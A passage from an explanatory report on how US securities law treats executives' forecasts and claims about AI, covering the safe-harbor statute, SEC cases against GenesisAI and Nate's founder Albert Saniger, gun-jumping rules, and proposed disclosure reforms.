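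| Listed company's call with investors | Zuckerberg on Llama 4, 2024 | Yes | Statutory, with warnings or without proof that the speaker knew the forecast was false |

Zuckerberg had more legal protection for his forecast that Llama 4 would need almost ten times the compute than Amodei had for his forecast of $10 billion models. Amodei probably faced little legal risk anyway, because he was speculating about the industry on a podcast, not selling shares. The safe-harbor statute did not require either man to update his forecast when it turned out wrong, so the lack of a correction does not show that he still believes it.

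The statutory protection does not stop the SEC from bringing its own case. In August 2026 the agency filed settled charges against GenesisAI, a start-up that ran a marketplace for AI models, and its founder. The company had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 investors with projections of as much as $250 million in revenue by 2024. According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the projections had no reasonable basis because the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and was never commercially viable. The agency alleged negligence, not deliberate fraud, and the founder agreed to pay about $109,000 without admitting the allegations. The case concerned the basis for the forecast rather than its accuracy, so a forecast with a reasonable basis can be lawful even if it is wrong by a factor of ten.

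### A false claim about AI

The SEC's case against Albert Saniger concerns a claim about what a product could do. Saniger founded Nate, a private company with a shopping app, and raised over $42 million after telling investors that the app used AI to complete purchases without human involvement. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), its summary of the charges, the SEC alleges that contract workers entered the orders by hand and that he knew it. Saniger has pleaded not guilty in a parallel criminal case. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's memo from mid-2026, describes the matter as the first over AI disclosures to head towards trial instead of a settlement.

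A news report in June 2022 cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to The D&O Diary (2025), the company could not complete the funding round then under way and closed in January 2023. This supports the argument that lies get exposed, but by the SEC's account Saniger had been marketing the app as AI-powered since spring 2019. If an almost entirely false claim lasted three years, a training cost wrong by a factor of two could last much longer. The cases that Quinn Emanuel surveys are about what a technology could do, and none concerns the cost of training a model.

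### What companies have to disclose

US securities law doesn't require a company to publish the cost of each model, even in a registration statement. Outside a filing, an executive can stay silent about costs as long as leaving them out doesn't make what the executive does say misleading.

"Gun-jumping" rules also prohibit companies from making certain communications while they are going public. This may be one reason Daniela Amodei gave no amount in June and declined to comment on whether Anthropic was racing to list first. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of these rules, which are more than 20 years old, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes 'Gun-Jumping' Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

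A week earlier, the SEC had proposed letting large new public companies avoid many of its strongest disclosure rules for up to five years, according to Bloomberg's *SEC Floats Reducing Issuer Disclosures in Push for More IPOs* (2026). If both changes take effect, executives may be able to say more about costs during a share sale, and their companies may not have to report as much afterward.
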